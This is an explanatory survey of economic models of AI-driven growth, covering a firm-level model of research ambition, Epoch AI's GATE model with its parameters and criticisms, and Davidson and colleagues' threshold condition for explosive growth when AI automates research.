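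Their numbers for this version are harder to accept. They report long-run growth of nearly 15% a year at the start of the century, falling to about −3%. But the model's AI equation does not depend on general technology, and with their exponents of 0.1 and 0.14, AI knowledge can grow in the long run at only 0.71 times the rate of population growth, or 0.36% a year at the start of the century. If both kinds of knowledge grow together, general technology cannot grow faster than that.

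### When firms aim for nearer ideas

An idea production function usually treats every idea as the same size. Bazzichi, Riccaboni and Castellacci (2026), in *Bridging Distant Ideas*, let firms choose how ambitious their research is. A new idea combines two existing ones, and the distance d between them measures how unrelated they are. Combining distant ideas succeeds less often but raises the stock of knowledge more when it does. With f for the share of research tasks that AI performs and N for the amount of research activity, their baseline parameters give

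g = H · ln(1 + d^0.6)

H = 0.1 · N^0.5 · e^(0.5·d) · e^(−d / (1 + 2f))

H is the number of successful combinations a year, and the logarithm is the gain from each. The last factor in H is the penalty for distance between ideas, which AI reduces. The factor before it represents the opportunities that the previous discovery opened. There are more of these if that discovery joined distant ideas. N has an exponent below 1 because firms hinder one another.

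A successful firm earns a monopoly profit until the next discovery displaces it. More automation therefore has two opposing effects on d, the distance between the ideas a firm chooses to combine. It makes distant combinations more likely to succeed, which encourages firms to try them. It also makes research cheaper and more productive for everyone, so more firms enter and each monopoly ends sooner. A firm that combines distant ideas loses most from this, because its discovery gives rivals more to build on. When the second effect outweighs the first, firms combine ideas that are closer together.

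Bazzichi and colleagues set the cost of AI at 0.2 relative to labour. A fully automated project then costs a fifth as much as one done by people, and a half-automated project costs about 45% as much. In their baseline, d peaks when AI does about 80% of the tasks, but growth keeps rising. Growth rises and then falls only under a different set of parameters, in which distant combinations pay more (the exponent 0.6 becomes 0.8), discoveries open more opportunities (0.5·d becomes d) and firms interfere less with one another (N^0.5 becomes N^0.7). Bazzichi and colleagues place that growth peak at an automation share of around 0.7. Solving their two equilibrium conditions for both sets of parameters gives these approximate values:

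| Automation share | Distance, baseline | Growth, baseline | Distance, alternative | Growth, alternative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.10 | 0.3% | 0.10 | 0.02% |
| 0.25 | 0.15 | 0.6% | 0.15 | 0.09% |
| 0.5 | 0.18 | 0.9% | 0.12 | 0.16% |
| 0.7 | 0.19 | 1.2% | 0.08 | 0.18% |
| 1 | 0.19 | 1.7% | 0.04 | 0.17% |

The retreat in growth is small in both cases. In the baseline, distance falls by about 1% between its peak and full automation. In the alternative case, distance falls by three quarters, but more frequent discoveries make up for most of that loss. Growth falls by less than a tenth from its peak and stays more than seven times as high as without AI.

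Bazzichi and colleagues describe their parameters as illustrative and did not fit them to data. The decline in distance disappears if discoveries open the same number of opportunities whatever their distance, or if crowding among firms is severe. In a simulation with half the tasks automated, when the relative cost of AI falls from 0.2 to 0.1 as knowledge accumulates, more firms enter, distance shrinks and growth rises. If the cost rises to 1 instead, firms attempt more distant combinations but growth slows.

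The March 2026 version of the paper concluded that full automation would reduce the distance to zero. This followed directly from its assumption that the usefulness of AI falls to nothing as the last human tasks disappear, because AI favours well-explored fields and gives competing firms similar suggestions. The revised version drops this assumption, and distance under full automation stays above zero.

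A test would start by measuring distance, which Bazzichi and colleagues suggest doing with patent citations or the similarity of scientific texts. Some evidence already points towards narrower research. Bazzichi and colleagues cite work by Hao and colleagues (2026) indicating that AI reduces the range of topics scientists study. Besiroglu and colleagues describe an earlier finding that papers using deep learning contain fewer new pairings of cited work, although they attract more citations on average. Neither result identifies the cause, and researchers might narrow their topics simply because AI works best where data are plentiful.

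The competition mechanism implies, more specifically, that where automation has shortened the time before a rival supersedes an invention, firms will retreat to nearer ideas only if breakthroughs lead to many follow-up discoveries. A study could compare industries on these two measures before and after their laboratories adopted AI.

### Equations and measurements

Besiroglu and colleagues estimated their new parameter, the capital share, from data on AI research. The form of their equation implies that a higher capital share speeds up long-run growth, but the predicted doubling depends on a borrowed β of 0.5. In the main model of Almeida and colleagues, whether growth is steady or explosive depends on measured numbers, although the measurements come from chips and the wider economy. The results of their other two versions depend mainly on the equation, since each makes an exponent change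 with the level of AI according to a rule they chose without evidence. The rise and fall of growth in *Bridging Distant Ideas* depends on both the equation and the parameters, neither of which was measured.

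## How does Epoch AI's GATE model work, and what does it predict?

Most of the models so far fix the growth of research effort in advance or tie it to total output. The Growth and AI Transition Endogenous model, or GATE, instead calculates how much spending on AI would make an economy's consumption over time as valuable as possible. Erdil, Potlogea, Besiroglu and colleagues (2025) set out the equations in *GATE*, and Epoch AI offers an online version that lets anyone change the assumptions.

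GATE models AI and the economy as a feedback loop. Investment goes into buying chips and into research on better chips and AI software, all of which raise effective compute. Part of that compute trains AI systems, and the size of the largest training run determines which tasks AI can do. The rest runs the trained systems and determines how many "digital workers" do those tasks. More workers produce more output, and part of the extra output is reinvested in chips and research.

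AI does no research in GATE. Progress in chips and software depends on how much money goes into it, and TFP in the rest of the economy stays constant. Growth comes almost entirely from a larger workforce, most of it digital. Tom Davidson's 2023 report *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds* is the source of the link from effective compute to the share of tasks AI can do. GATE combines this link with a standard growth model in which a single planner chooses every investment.

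### From money to effective compute

GATE measures computing in floating-point operations (FLOP), the arithmetic steps a chip performs. Hardware efficiency, H, is the number of operations a year that one dollar of chips can deliver. It starts at 10^18, roughly the figure for Nvidia's H100 chip at $40,000. Software efficiency, S, is the number of operations with 2025 algorithms needed to match one operation with a given year's algorithms, so it starts at 1.

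Both follow the idea production function, with research spending I in place of researchers and one extra factor at the end:

growth of H = θ_H · I_H^λ_H · H^(−β_H) · log(H_max / H) / log(H_max / H_0)

growth of S = θ_S · I_S^λ_S · S^(−β_S) · log(S_max / S) / log(S_max / S_0)

The constants θ_H and θ_S match the growth rates assumed for 2025, which are 27.5% a year for hardware and 70% for software. The last factor equals 1 at the start and falls to zero as the technology approaches its limit. By default, hardware can improve 100,000-fold, to 10^23 operations per year per dollar, and software 10,000-fold. Once software has improved 100-fold, it is halfway to its limit on a logarithmic scale, so the factor halves its growth.

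The default λ is 0.14 for both hardware and software research, so doubling the budget speeds up progress by only 10%. Better software improves every chip already installed, whereas a better chip design helps only new purchases. About 30% of the stock of chips wears out each year.

Buying chips quickly is expensive. If a year's purchases add a fraction x to the existing stock of computing, the default settings multiply the ordinary price by

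((1 + 2x)^4 − 1) / (8x)

In GATE, adding a tenth to the stock of chips in a year costs about a third more than the ordinary price. Adding half costs 3.75 times the ordinary price, and doubling the stock costs ten times. The formula's time scale is based on chip factories, which take about two years to build. Its fourth power reflects an assumption that chips are harder to scale up than other equipment. For ordinary capital, investing 20% of the stock in a year adds only 10% to the cost.

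Effective compute is the stock of computing multiplied by S. Waste heat also limits the stock to 2 × 10^38 operations a year, but the stock is far below that limit when the simulation begins.

### From computing to digital workers

Each year the planner divides effective compute between training and running AI systems. Training compute adds to a single, continuous training run, which starts at 5 × 10^25 operations, the estimated size of the run behind Google's Gemini Ultra. Running a system for longer can partly make up for less training. By default, using 100 times as much compute to run a system raises its capability as much as using 10 times as much to train it. The system can become at most as capable as one trained with about 316 times as much compute.

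With that boost included, call the capability of the best system C. The share of tasks that AI can do is then

f = 0.1 + 0.9 × (log C − log C_start) / (log C_full − log C_start)

Below C_start the share stays at 10%, and above C_full it is 100%. The default C_full is 10^36.5 operations. C_start, at about 10^30.6, is a little under halfway from today's largest training run to C_full, again on a logarithmic scale. Between the two, each tenfold increase in training adds about 15 percentage points to f. The defaults imply these training runs:

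| Share of tasks AI can do | Training run needed (effective operations) | Multiple of the largest run at the start of 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| 10% (rise begins) | 1.1 × 10^28 | 230 |
| 30% | 2.4 × 10^29 | 4,800 |
| 50% | 5 × 10^30 | 100,000 |
| 70% | 1 × 10^32 | 2.1 million |
| 100% | 1 × 10^34 | 200 million |

GATE's planner can quickly reach the 230-fold increase in training that automation requires, because it may move any of the world's computing for running AI systems into training. That computing starts at about 10^28 operations a year, enough in one year for a training run 200 times as large as any before it. In reality, competing firms own those chips and use them for their own products, so automation starts much sooner in GATE than it could under separate ownership.

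The number of digital workers on a task is the computing assigned to it divided by the computing needed to match one human worker for a year. The computing needed per worker rises from 10^15 operations for the easiest task, based on early programs that read printed characters, to 10^24 for the hardest, based on an estimate of the human brain's computing power. The starting computing stock of 10^28 operations could match only 10,000 people on the hardest task. On a task three tenths of the way up the scale, it could match about 20 billion people if a large enough system existed. A system trained with a tenth of the computing a task requires needs 100 times as much computing to run.

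### From tasks to output

GATE combines tasks with the same kind of formula as the earlier models, spread over a continuous range of tasks numbered from 0 to 1:

T = [ ∫ T_i^ρ di ]^(1/ρ)

T_i is the amount of work on task i. On tasks that AI can do, it is the sum of human and digital workers; on the others it is human workers alone. Output is then

Y = A · T^(1−α−μ) · K^α · F^μ

where K is ordinary capital, F is land or natural resources and A is TFP, which stays constant. The default α is 0.35 and μ is 0, so the formula becomes A · T^0.65 · K^0.35.

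The default ρ is −0.65, equivalent to an elasticity of substitution of about 0.61, so tasks that only people can do limit total output. By default, the model assumes that people whose tasks AI takes over move at once to the remaining human tasks. The alternative setting is the opposite extreme, in which nobody ever changes task. The table shows how far output could rise, compared with an economy in which people do everything, if digital workers were unlimited on every automated task.

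| Share automated | Workers move, capital unchanged | Workers move, capital grows with output | Workers stay put, capital grows with output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 1.8 times | 2.5 times | 1.7 times |
| 50% | 3.1 | 5.8 | 2.9 |
| 70% | 7.3 | 21 | 6.4 |
| 90% | 45 | 345 | 35 |

The middle column follows the rule T = L · (1 − f)^(−2.54), where L is the number of human workers. The exponent comes from 1 − 1/ρ. Growth in this ceiling is therefore

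2.54 × (share of all tasks newly automated in a year) / (share still human)

If AI takes over 7 of every 100 tasks in a year, the ceiling rises at about 25% a year when 30% of tasks are already automated, and at 44% a year when 60% are. Aghion and colleagues found the same effect for research, where people concentrate on a shrinking set of tasks, and here it applies to all work.

### What the planner maximises

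The planner chooses the path that maximises

∫ e^(−(δ − n)t) · (c^(1−η) − 1) / (1 − η) dt

where c is consumption per person, δ is the rate at which future consumption loses value (5% a year), n is population growth (0.25% a year) and η, set at 1.45, measures how quickly extra consumption loses value as people get richer. With that η, an extra dollar is worth only 37% as much to someone who consumes twice as much. Each year the planner divides output among consumption, ordinary capital, chips, hardware research and software research.

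The planner has perfect foresight and knows how every future research budget will turn out, exactly how much computing each task will need, and that AI will eventually be able to do all of the tasks. The equations have no exact solution, so a computer starts with a guess for 160 years of decisions, improves it step by step and reports the first 80 years. The search can go wrong, so Epoch AI advises users who get an odd result to change the settings slightly and check whether the result persists.

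The largest omission is TFP growth. GATE has no technical progress outside AI, and AI does not speed up research in medicine, materials or any other field. The *GATE* paper explains that adding this effect would make growth hyperbolic for many parameter values, so consumption would have no upper bound and the planner's problem would be hard to solve. The paper also acknowledges that leaving the effect out may make the estimates too conservative.

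The model's predictions for the years after full automation are unreliable for another reason. In GATE, training matters mainly because it lets AI do more of the tasks that people do, so the planner stops training once AI can do all of them. In reality, better systems might do valuable things that no human can. Epoch AI warns in its documentation that the model probably predicts this period poorly.

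### Where the default numbers come from

| Parameter | Default | Evidence behind it |
|---|---|---|
| ρ, substitution between tasks | −0.65 | Estimates of how easily capital replaces labour in the United States |
| α, capital elasticity of output | 0.35 | Capital's usual share of income |
| λ_H and λ_S, response to research spending | 0.14 | The progress of a chess program, scaled down |
| β_H, diminishing returns in hardware | 0.0769 | Graphics chips, 2006 to 2022 |
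| β_S, diminishing returns in software | 0.32 | Software in several fields, including vision and chess |
| Hardware limit | 10^23 FLOP per year per dollar | Energy efficiency of current chip technology |
| Software limit | 10^4 times the 2025 level | The past decade's progress, repeated once |
| Computing for full automation | 10^36.5 effective FLOP | Comparisons with the brain and with evolution |

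Epoch AI regards these settings as the most important: the computing needed for full automation, the point at which automation starts to rise, and the returns to hardware and software research. The computing requirement comes from a 2020 draft report on AI timelines by Ajeya Cotra, and GATE allows values from 10^33 to 10^41 operations, a 100-million-fold range. According to the *GATE* paper, there is only weak evidence for the point at which automation starts to rise.

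The value of ρ comes from Knoblach, Rössler and Zwerschke's (2019) survey of earlier estimates, which puts the elasticity of substitution between capital and labour at 0.45 to 0.87. GATE uses roughly the middle of that range as the elasticity between tasks, which is a different quantity. Knowing how easily a factory can replace workers with machines doesn't help much in estimating how easily an economy can replace medical care with legal advice.

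GATE's research parameters are inconsistent. The model starts with a λ of 0.4, which Erdil and colleagues estimated for researchers working on the chess program Stockfish. It multiplies this by 0.35 to get 0.14, because extra money partly raises the price of research instead of buying more of it. But it calculates the diminishing-returns parameters from the original 0.4. Davidson estimated returns to hardware research of 5.2, and 0.4 divided by 5.2 gives the 0.0769 in the table. Since the equation uses a λ of 0.14, its returns to hardware research are 0.14 / 0.0769, or about 1.8. Its returns to software research are 0.44, although the paper cites 1.25.

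Epoch AI's documentation for the online tool lists returns of 5.2 for hardware and 1.25 for software, with the same λ of 0.14. These imply a β of about 0.027 for hardware and 0.11 for software, so the paper and the documentation describe different models. After a 100-fold improvement in software, progress on a given budget slows to 23% of its original speed with the paper's β and to 60% with the documentation's. The limit on software then halves both speeds. Returns to software research are below 1 in the paper and above 1 in the documentation, which matters in principle, but the limits prevent runaway growth in both versions.

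The hardware limit also depends on a doubtful choice of numerical precision. The *GATE* paper takes a physical limit of about 5 × 10^15 operations per joule for calculations with 4-bit numbers, and calculates a limit of about 3 × 10^14 for more precise 16-bit numbers. It then divides the 4-bit figure by an assumed future electricity price, which gives a limit of about 10^23 operations per dollar. Using the 16-bit figure would lower this to about 10^22. Both values are within the range that GATE allows.

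GATE assumes that software can improve by at most a factor of 10,000, about as much as algorithms improved in the previous decade. This limit is cautious compared with two rough estimates. One, based on the smallest amount of computing that could train an image classifier, suggests that software could improve by a factor of 10 billion. The other, based on the computing that a human brain does in 30 years, suggests a factor of 1 trillion.

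### How fast the simulated economy grows

Under GATE's default settings, world output may grow by more than 20% a year when AI has automated only 30% of tasks, according to *AI and explosive growth redux* (Potlogea and Ho, 2025). Growth passes 30% a year, the threshold for explosive growth, once AI has automated somewhere between 50% and 70% of tasks. The model predicts growth of 23% in 2027. By contrast, Potlogea and Ho cite the economist Daron Acemoglu as expecting AI to add less than 2% to American output over ten years.

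Potlogea and Ho expected full automation to produce explosive growth, but were surprised that growth speeds up so long before that point. They had also expected unautomated tasks to hold the economy back more, but in most runs with a much more negative ρ, growth still accelerated greatly in the first five years.

The ceiling formula above explains part of the surprise. The *GATE* paper estimates that computing currently grows about threefold a year, or 100,000-fold a decade. At that pace, once training passes C_start, AI would automate another 7 to 8 percentage points of all tasks each year. With 30% of tasks already automated and enough digital workers, the ceiling on output would then rise by about 18% a year with capital fixed and about 27% if capital kept up. Growth this fast does not require extraordinary investment. The growth rate at a given automation share therefore depends mainly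 on the assumed link between computing and tasks, and on ρ.

Growth of 23% in 2027 requires the planner to spend a large part of world output on AI from the first year and to direct the world's AI computing as a single owner would. Potlogea and Ho call the speed of the default run "far too aggressive to be plausible" and consider the 2027 figure extremely unlikely to be right. Epoch AI recommends the model for studying how automation, investment and growth affect one another, but warns that the numbers are much less reliable. It does not present any of GATE's output as its own forecast.

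### Three added frictions

Potlogea and Ho then tried to slow the model down with three optional additions. The first, the research wedge, makes the planner behave as if each dollar of research spending were worth a tenth as much, because firms capture only part of the benefit of their research. The second adds uncertainty, so the planner starts out believing there is a 50% chance that AI can never do more than 30% of tasks. The third stops workers from ever changing tasks.

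With all three in place, output grows by 12% a year when AI has automated 40% of tasks, about as fast as the fastest-growing East Asian economies of the twentieth century. Growth still becomes explosive around full automation. Potlogea and Ho conclude that the large acceleration is a robust finding.

It is less robust than this suggests, because two of the frictions are weak. Research spending enters the growth equation with an exponent of 0.14, so dividing it by ten lowers the expected speed of progress by only 28%. This may be why they found that the wedge barely changed the initial investment. The published formula for the planner's expected return also appears to lack a factor. As written, it makes research look more rewarding as the wedge increases.

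The planner's uncertainty ends once AI can do more than 30% of tasks, because that rules out the pessimistic case. At 40%, where Potlogea and Ho measure growth of 12%, the planner is again certain that AI will eventually do every task. Uncertainty can delay investment before AI passes 30%, but modeling an economy in which automation actually stops requires a separate setting. Epoch AI reports that growth before automation reaches this limit is usually similar to growth without a limit, as long as AI can still do a large enough share of tasks.

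Only the third friction directly weakens the effect of automation. If workers do not change occupation, the factor of 2.54 in the growth formula falls to 1.54, so the same pace of automation raises the ceiling about 40% more slowly. This assumption is also the least realistic of the three, since some workers do change occupation.

### Predicted and actual investment

In the default run, the planner spends $25 trillion on AI in 2025, about 24% of world output. Adding the research wedge and the uncertainty, but not the restriction on workers, cuts this to about $16 trillion, or about 15%.

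Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta together spent about $410 billion on capital investment in 2025, according to *Google, Microsoft, Meta, and Amazon capex spending to hit $725 billion in 2026* (Tom's Hardware, 2026). The planner's figure of $25 trillion is about 60 times as large. The comparison is rough, because some of the $410 billion went to things unrelated to AI, such as warehouses, while other companies and governments also invested in AI. But even if total AI investment were three times what the four companies spent, the planner's figure would still be 20 times as large. Even at the growth rate of about 77% planned for 2026, the four companies would need seven years to reach $25 trillion.

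Potlogea and Ho justify the size of the planner's budget by comparing it with the world's wage bill, about $50 trillion a year. If AI could do all of that work, getting it sooner could be worth a very large investment. Under the output equation, doubling effective labour with capital unchanged would raise output by 57%, or more than $60 trillion a year. On these figures, spending $25 trillion is worthwhile if it brings full automation forward by about six months.

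But most of the money would go toward the steeply higher prices of buying chips quickly. Taken at face value, the published starting values imply that spending $25 trillion on chips in the first year instead of $200 billion would buy only about four times as much new computing. The model's planner accepts these prices because it knows that automation will come and what it will be worth, but a real investor would have to pay them without knowing either.

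If consumption per person grows by 20% a year, people will soon be much richer, so the planner has good reason to consume more now and invest less. With a δ of 5% and an η of 1.45, it accepts only investments that return more than 5% + 1.45 × 20%, or 34% a year. It still spends a quarter of world output on AI, so the returns in the model must be very high.

If investors expected such returns, they would borrow heavily to build chip factories and push up interest rates. Either the world is missing an extraordinary opportunity or GATE overstates it, and Potlogea and Ho consider both explanations for the gap. They list possible obstacles, including future regulation, heavy taxes on AI profits, the unknown cost of automating physical work, and investors' tendency to follow one another or assume that things will stay normal. They also accept that GATE may be wrong in ways that investors can see.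 They still treat the result as some evidence that the world invests too little, leaving aside the harm that AI development might do.

That inference is weak without an independent reason to trust the model's investment figure. The planner sets its budget from the same automation curve that produces the rapid growth, so the budget cannot confirm the growth. Epoch AI adds that the model looks for the best plan from the first year onwards, so its early investment need not match what people actually do. The current version has no prices, but the *GATE* paper notes that a version with markets would produce interest rates and wages, which researchers could compare with real ones.

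The gap also undermines GATE's timeline. The predicted 23% growth in 2027 depends on a spending path that the world did not follow in 2025 and, on the four companies' plans, is not following in 2026. The gap doesn't refute the growth rates that GATE gives for each automation share, which would apply whenever AI reached that share, provided that automation was then proceeding quickly.

### Criticisms and replies

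In the podcast episode *Techno-prophets try macroeconomics*, the economists Seth Benzell and Andrey Fradkin put the chance of growth as fast as GATE predicts for 2027 at about one in a thousand. Benzell pointed out that average output would have to rise that much across the whole world economy, which includes people who mine ore by hand or do low-skilled cleaning. Fradkin doubted that housing, politics or medical trials could change so much in two years. Both still took Epoch AI's work seriously, and Benzell thought beforehand that a model of this kind would very likely be useful for exploring scenarios.

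Their more important objection is that the curve relating computing to automated tasks is arbitrary. Benzell wished that more of the effort spent on modelling chips had gone into it. This is a serious weakness, because growth at each automation share depends largely on the curve's slope. The *GATE* paper replies that the curve is a simple choice, that the model can accept any other, and that users can vary its slope, but this reply provides no evidence for the curve.

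Benzell also mocked the assumption that AI already does 10% of tasks, saying that the number came from nowhere, but GATE gives two reasons for it. If AI did 10% of tasks, the model would reproduce the share of world output that went to computing in the 2000s, and an earlier study found that automation had changed the content of American work by about 10% between 1987 and 2017. Both reasons are indirect, and the first depends on the rest of the model being right.

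Another objection is that GATE gives every pair of tasks the same elasticity of substitution. Some tasks must be done together, such as washing and cutting hair, but people can enjoy a podcast without its transcript. Benzell and Fradkin add that automating a task often produces something nobody would have paid a person to make, such as the transcript, and so saves little labour. The *GATE* paper acknowledges that the relation between human and AI work is too varied to capture in one number and will probably change over time. AI that handles routine work might first make experienced staff more valuable and later replace them, which a constant ρ cannot represent. The model also leaves out the emergence of new kinds of human work, which is the usual reason economists give for doubting that automation will ever be complete.

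Sceptics also point to omissions in GATE. Firms take time to adopt a technology, but in GATE digital workers can take over a task as soon as AI can do it. The model does not distinguish physical from mental work, so it cannot represent a shortage of robots. It leaves out market power, which could lead firms to supply fewer digital workers than the planner would. It also treats computing as the only input to better AI, although suitable training data may run out.

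Moving data between chips may also limit training. The *GATE* paper cites work by Erdil and Schneider-Joseph (2024) suggesting that this could severely constrain runs larger than 10^28 to 10^31 operations. In GATE, automating everything takes a training run of 10^34 effective operations. Even with the full 10,000-fold improvement in software, that run would take 10^30 actual operations, well within the range where this limit might apply.

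Some AI researchers object that software improves too slowly in GATE. They expect a software intelligence explosion, in which AI quickly improves its own software without many more chips. Potlogea and Ho accept that this can't happen in GATE in its usual form. Software could improve by several factors of ten in a year only if the whole economy grew by something like 1,000% a year. The cause is the λ of 0.14 on research spending. Even if software never got harder to improve and had no limit, a 100-fold improvement within a year would take research spending of about $3,500 trillion, some 30 times world output. These critics expect software research to expand by using more AI researchers on existing chips, which GATE doesn't allow.

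Potlogea and Ho answer the sceptics partly by pointing to the three frictions. They also argue that adding bottlenecks until the model gives a moderate answer would amount to choosing the answer in advance. That is a fair reason not to add bottlenecks at will, but leaving one out is also a choice. Slow adoption and the lack of robots are well-known features of the economy, so a modeller could include them without aiming for a low prediction.

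They argue more broadly that criticism comes from both directions, so confidence at either extreme is a mistake. An example would be putting the chance that growth above 30% a year is possible this century below 1% or above 99%. The uncertainty in the inputs alone supports this modest conclusion. But the omissions matter at different times, so they do not cancel out. Slow adoption, missing robots and scattered ownership of chips would hold growth back in the first years of automation, when GATE's predictions look least plausible. The missing TFP growth would matter most later, when much of the work is automated and a larger digital workforce could also do research.

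## How much research must be automated before growth accelerates without limit?

GATE leaves out the possibility that AI does research. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) models it. The paper appeared in May 2026 through the National Bureau of Economic Research (NBER), an American organisation that circulates economics papers before journals publish them. Tom Davidson also wrote the 2023 report that supplied GATE's link between computing and tasks. The new paper derives a one-line condition for how much of the economy AI must automate for growth to keep accelerating. Davidson, Halperin and colleagues call such growth "explosive", which is the same as "hyperbolic" in the terms used so far.

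### Three research sectors and two loops

The model has three research sectors, each with its own idea production function. Software and hardware research raise the same two efficiencies as in GATE. General research improves technology everywhere else and so raises TFP. A fourth sector produces ordinary goods and services.

Effective compute, C, is the product of software efficiency S, hardware efficiency H and the stock of chips K. A 1% gain in any one of the three therefore raises C by 1%. In every sector, AI running on this compute performs a share f of the work that people used to do. Research effort in a sector with L human researchers is

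R = C^f · L^(1−f)

This is the Cobb-Douglas form, in which σ is 1.

Two feedback loops connect the sectors. In the technological loop, better software and hardware raise effective compute, which supplies more AI researchers, who improve software and hardware further. In the economic loop, more AI workers produce more goods and AI researchers improve general technology, so output rises. The economy invests part of the extra output in chips, which supply still more AI workers. Diminishing returns in every research sector weaken both loops.

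### From one sector to the whole economy

Suppose that software improves by 1% while hardware and the stock of chips stay constant. Effective compute then rises by 1%, and research effort by f_S percent, where f_S is the share of software research that AI performs. Each 1% of extra effort eventually improves software by r_S percent, where r_S is the returns to software research. The original gain therefore leads to a further gain of f_S · r_S percent, which leads to another, and so on. If f_S · r_S is below 1, the gains shrink each round and their total is finite. If it is above 1, each gain is larger than the one before, and software improves faster and faster.

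If r_S is 2, automating half of software research would reach the threshold. If r_S is 1, full automation would reach the threshold but not exceed it, and software would then improve at a constant exponential rate as long as the hardware stays the same.

Adding hardware research changes the calculation because the two sectors share the same compute. A 1% rise in effective compute now eventually improves software by f_S · r_S percent and hardware by f_H · r_H percent. Effective compute is the product of the two, so it rises by the sum. The condition for growth to accelerate without limit becomes

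f_S · r_S + f_H · r_H > 1

The two sectors can pass the threshold together even if neither does alone. If AI performs a tenth of the work in each, with r_S at 1 and r_H at 5, their contributions add up to 0.1 + 0.5 = 0.6. A 1% gain in compute eventually grows to 2.5% (1 + 0.6 + 0.36 and so on), and growth still settles down.

The economic loop adds the third component of effective compute, the stock of chips. Write α for the share of output that goes to capital, so that labour's share is 1 − α. When effective compute rises by 1%, the AI workers in production raise output directly by f_Y · (1 − α) percent, where f_Y is the share of production tasks that AI performs. AI researchers also raise general technology by f_A · r_A percent, and output by the same amount. The richer economy then accumulates more capital, which raises output again, and the whole chain multiplies the first gain by 1/(1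 − α). If chips keep pace with output, their stock rises by f_Y + f_A · r_A / (1 − α) percent. Adding this to the gains in software and hardware gives the full condition:

f_Y + f_S · r_S + f_H · r_H + f_A · r_A / (1 − α) > 1

The left-hand side is the combined strength of all the feedback, which equals the percentage by which effective compute eventually rises again after an initial 1% rise. In *Supercharging AI into explosive growth*, a summary for general readers, Davidson, Halperin and colleagues express the same idea in terms of money, writing that growth explodes when each dollar spent on running AI ultimately returns more than a dollar of output.

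### The thresholds

The condition needs only a few inputs. Davidson and colleagues set labour's share of income at 0.6. Their returns to general research are 0.32 and their returns to hardware research are 5, which are 1 divided by the β of 3.1 for the whole economy and the 0.2 for computer chips that Bloom and colleagues estimated. They set the returns to software research at 1, on much thinner evidence. With these values the condition becomes

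f_Y + f_S + 5 · f_H + 0.53 · f_A > 1

| Where AI performs the same share of tasks | Sum of the weights | Share needed |
|---|---|---|
| All four sectors | 7.53 | 13% |
| Software and hardware research | 6 | 17% |
| Hardware research only | 5 | 20% |
| Software research only | 1 | About 100% |
| General research only | 0.53 | Not reachable |

Hardware research supplies two thirds of the total feedback when AI automates every sector equally, which is why the threshold is as low as 13% and why leaving out production and general research raises it only to 17%. According to the summary article, automating a hardware research task has about ten times the effect of automating a task in the production of final goods. But the weights above give a ratio of five to one for production and a little over nine to one for general research.

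The 13% threshold therefore depends mainly on the returns to hardware research. GATE's published parameters imply hardware returns of about 1.8. Using 1.8 instead of 5 raises the uniform threshold to 23% and the threshold for hardware alone to 56%. Halving the returns to software research, from 1 to 0.5, raises the uniform threshold only from 13.3% to 14.2%.

Those percentages are shares of labour costs, not counts of jobs or tasks, because people in a Cobb-Douglas economy with competitive markets always spend the same share of their budget on a given group of tasks. If AI performed 13% of production tasks, measured this way, the owners of AI systems would earn the equivalent of 13% of today's wages. The world's wage bill is about $50 trillion a year, so they would earn around $6.5 trillion a year, or 16 times what Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta together invested in 2025. Meeting the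 condition requires firms to use AI for that work and pay for it, so a demonstration that a model can do the work is not enough.

Older machinery does not count towards f either. The model includes looms, tractors and ordinary office software in capital's 0.4 share of output, so f covers only the tasks that move from people to AI. GATE assumes that AI already performs 10% of tasks, but that figure is based partly on what computers did in past decades, so it does not mean that the economy is three quarters of the way to the threshold.

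### Why the first tasks matter little

Below the threshold, automation raises long-run growth by an amount that depends on how many rounds of feedback each gain sets off. If AI performs the same share f of tasks in every sector, and the numbers of workers and researchers grow at the same constant rate, the equations imply that long-run output growth is

(1 − f) / (1 − 7.53 · f)

times what it would be without AI. The numerator falls slightly as f rises, because people contribute to fewer tasks. The denominator is what remains after feedback has offset part of the diminishing returns, and it reaches zero at the threshold. The table assumes a workforce that grows by 1% a year.

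| Share of tasks automated in every sector | Long-run output growth | Multiple of growth without AI |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.5% | 1 |
| 2% | 1.8% | 1.2 |
| 4% | 2.1% | 1.4 |
| 6% | 2.6% | 1.7 |
| 8% | 3.5% | 2.3 |
| 10% | 5.6% | 3.6 |
| 12% | 14% | 9.2 |
| 13% | 65% | 42 |

Automating the first 2% of tasks adds about a quarter of a percentage point to yearly growth, while going from 10% to 12% adds more than eight points. Davidson and colleagues report that growth doubles when AI has automated 8% of tasks. The formula above, a simplification of their model, gives a little over 7%.

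This steepness makes it hard to learn from experience. An economist who measured the effect of automating 4% of research and extrapolated linearly would expect growth of about 3.4% at 13% automation, but the model predicts 65%. A small error in the estimated returns also moves the threshold, so near 13% the model is little help in predicting whether growth will be fast or infinite. The formula describes long-run growth, so an economy that jumped from 2% to 12% automation would not grow by 14% the next year, because the extra compute and ideas would take many years to accumulate.

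### Three simulated shocks

The condition shows whether growth eventually accelerates without limit, but not when. To estimate the timing, Davidson and colleagues calibrated a simple simulation to recent trends in AI progress and applied sudden, permanent increases in automation. They did not forecast when these increases would happen, so the simulated dates are counted from the increase, not from 2026.

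| Shock | Strength of feedback | Years to the singularity |
|---|---|---|
| All software research, 5% of tasks elsewhere | 1.33 | About 6 |
| 20% of tasks in every sector | 1.51 | About 9 |
| 15% of tasks in every sector | 1.13 | About 16 |

The main text of the May draft pairs the last two dates with the wrong shares. The order given here matches the note to the figure and is the only one that makes sense, because a larger share strengthens both loops.

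Although the software shock has weaker feedback than the 20% case, it reaches its singularity first because fully automating software research places most of the feedback in software, which improves faster than hardware. In the uniform cases, most of the feedback passes through hardware. The simulation starts with software improving by 110% a year and hardware by 37%. The 110% is a continuous rate, equivalent to tripling every year, and it matches the finding cited in the summary article that the computation needed for a given level of performance has fallen by about two thirds a year since 2012.

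If feedback is only just strong enough for growth to accelerate without limit, the acceleration takes a long time to become noticeable. In the simplest case, a technology improves itself at a growth rate proportional to its level raised to the power ε, and the time to the singularity is 1 divided by the product of ε and the starting growth rate. If growth starts at 50% a year, the singularity is four years away when ε is 0.5 and 40 years away when ε is 0.05. Davidson and colleagues also warn that near the threshold it may take many decades for output to become infinite, so an economy could satisfy their condition for a generation without anyone noticing.

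### Inside the six-year result

A stripped-down version of the software shock shows where the speed comes from. Keep the stock of chips and the number of human researchers constant, set λ to 1, and let a hardware improvement apply to every chip at once. The economic loop then disappears and only two equations remain:

growth of S = 1.10 · H

growth of H = 0.37 · S^0.05 · H^(−0.15)

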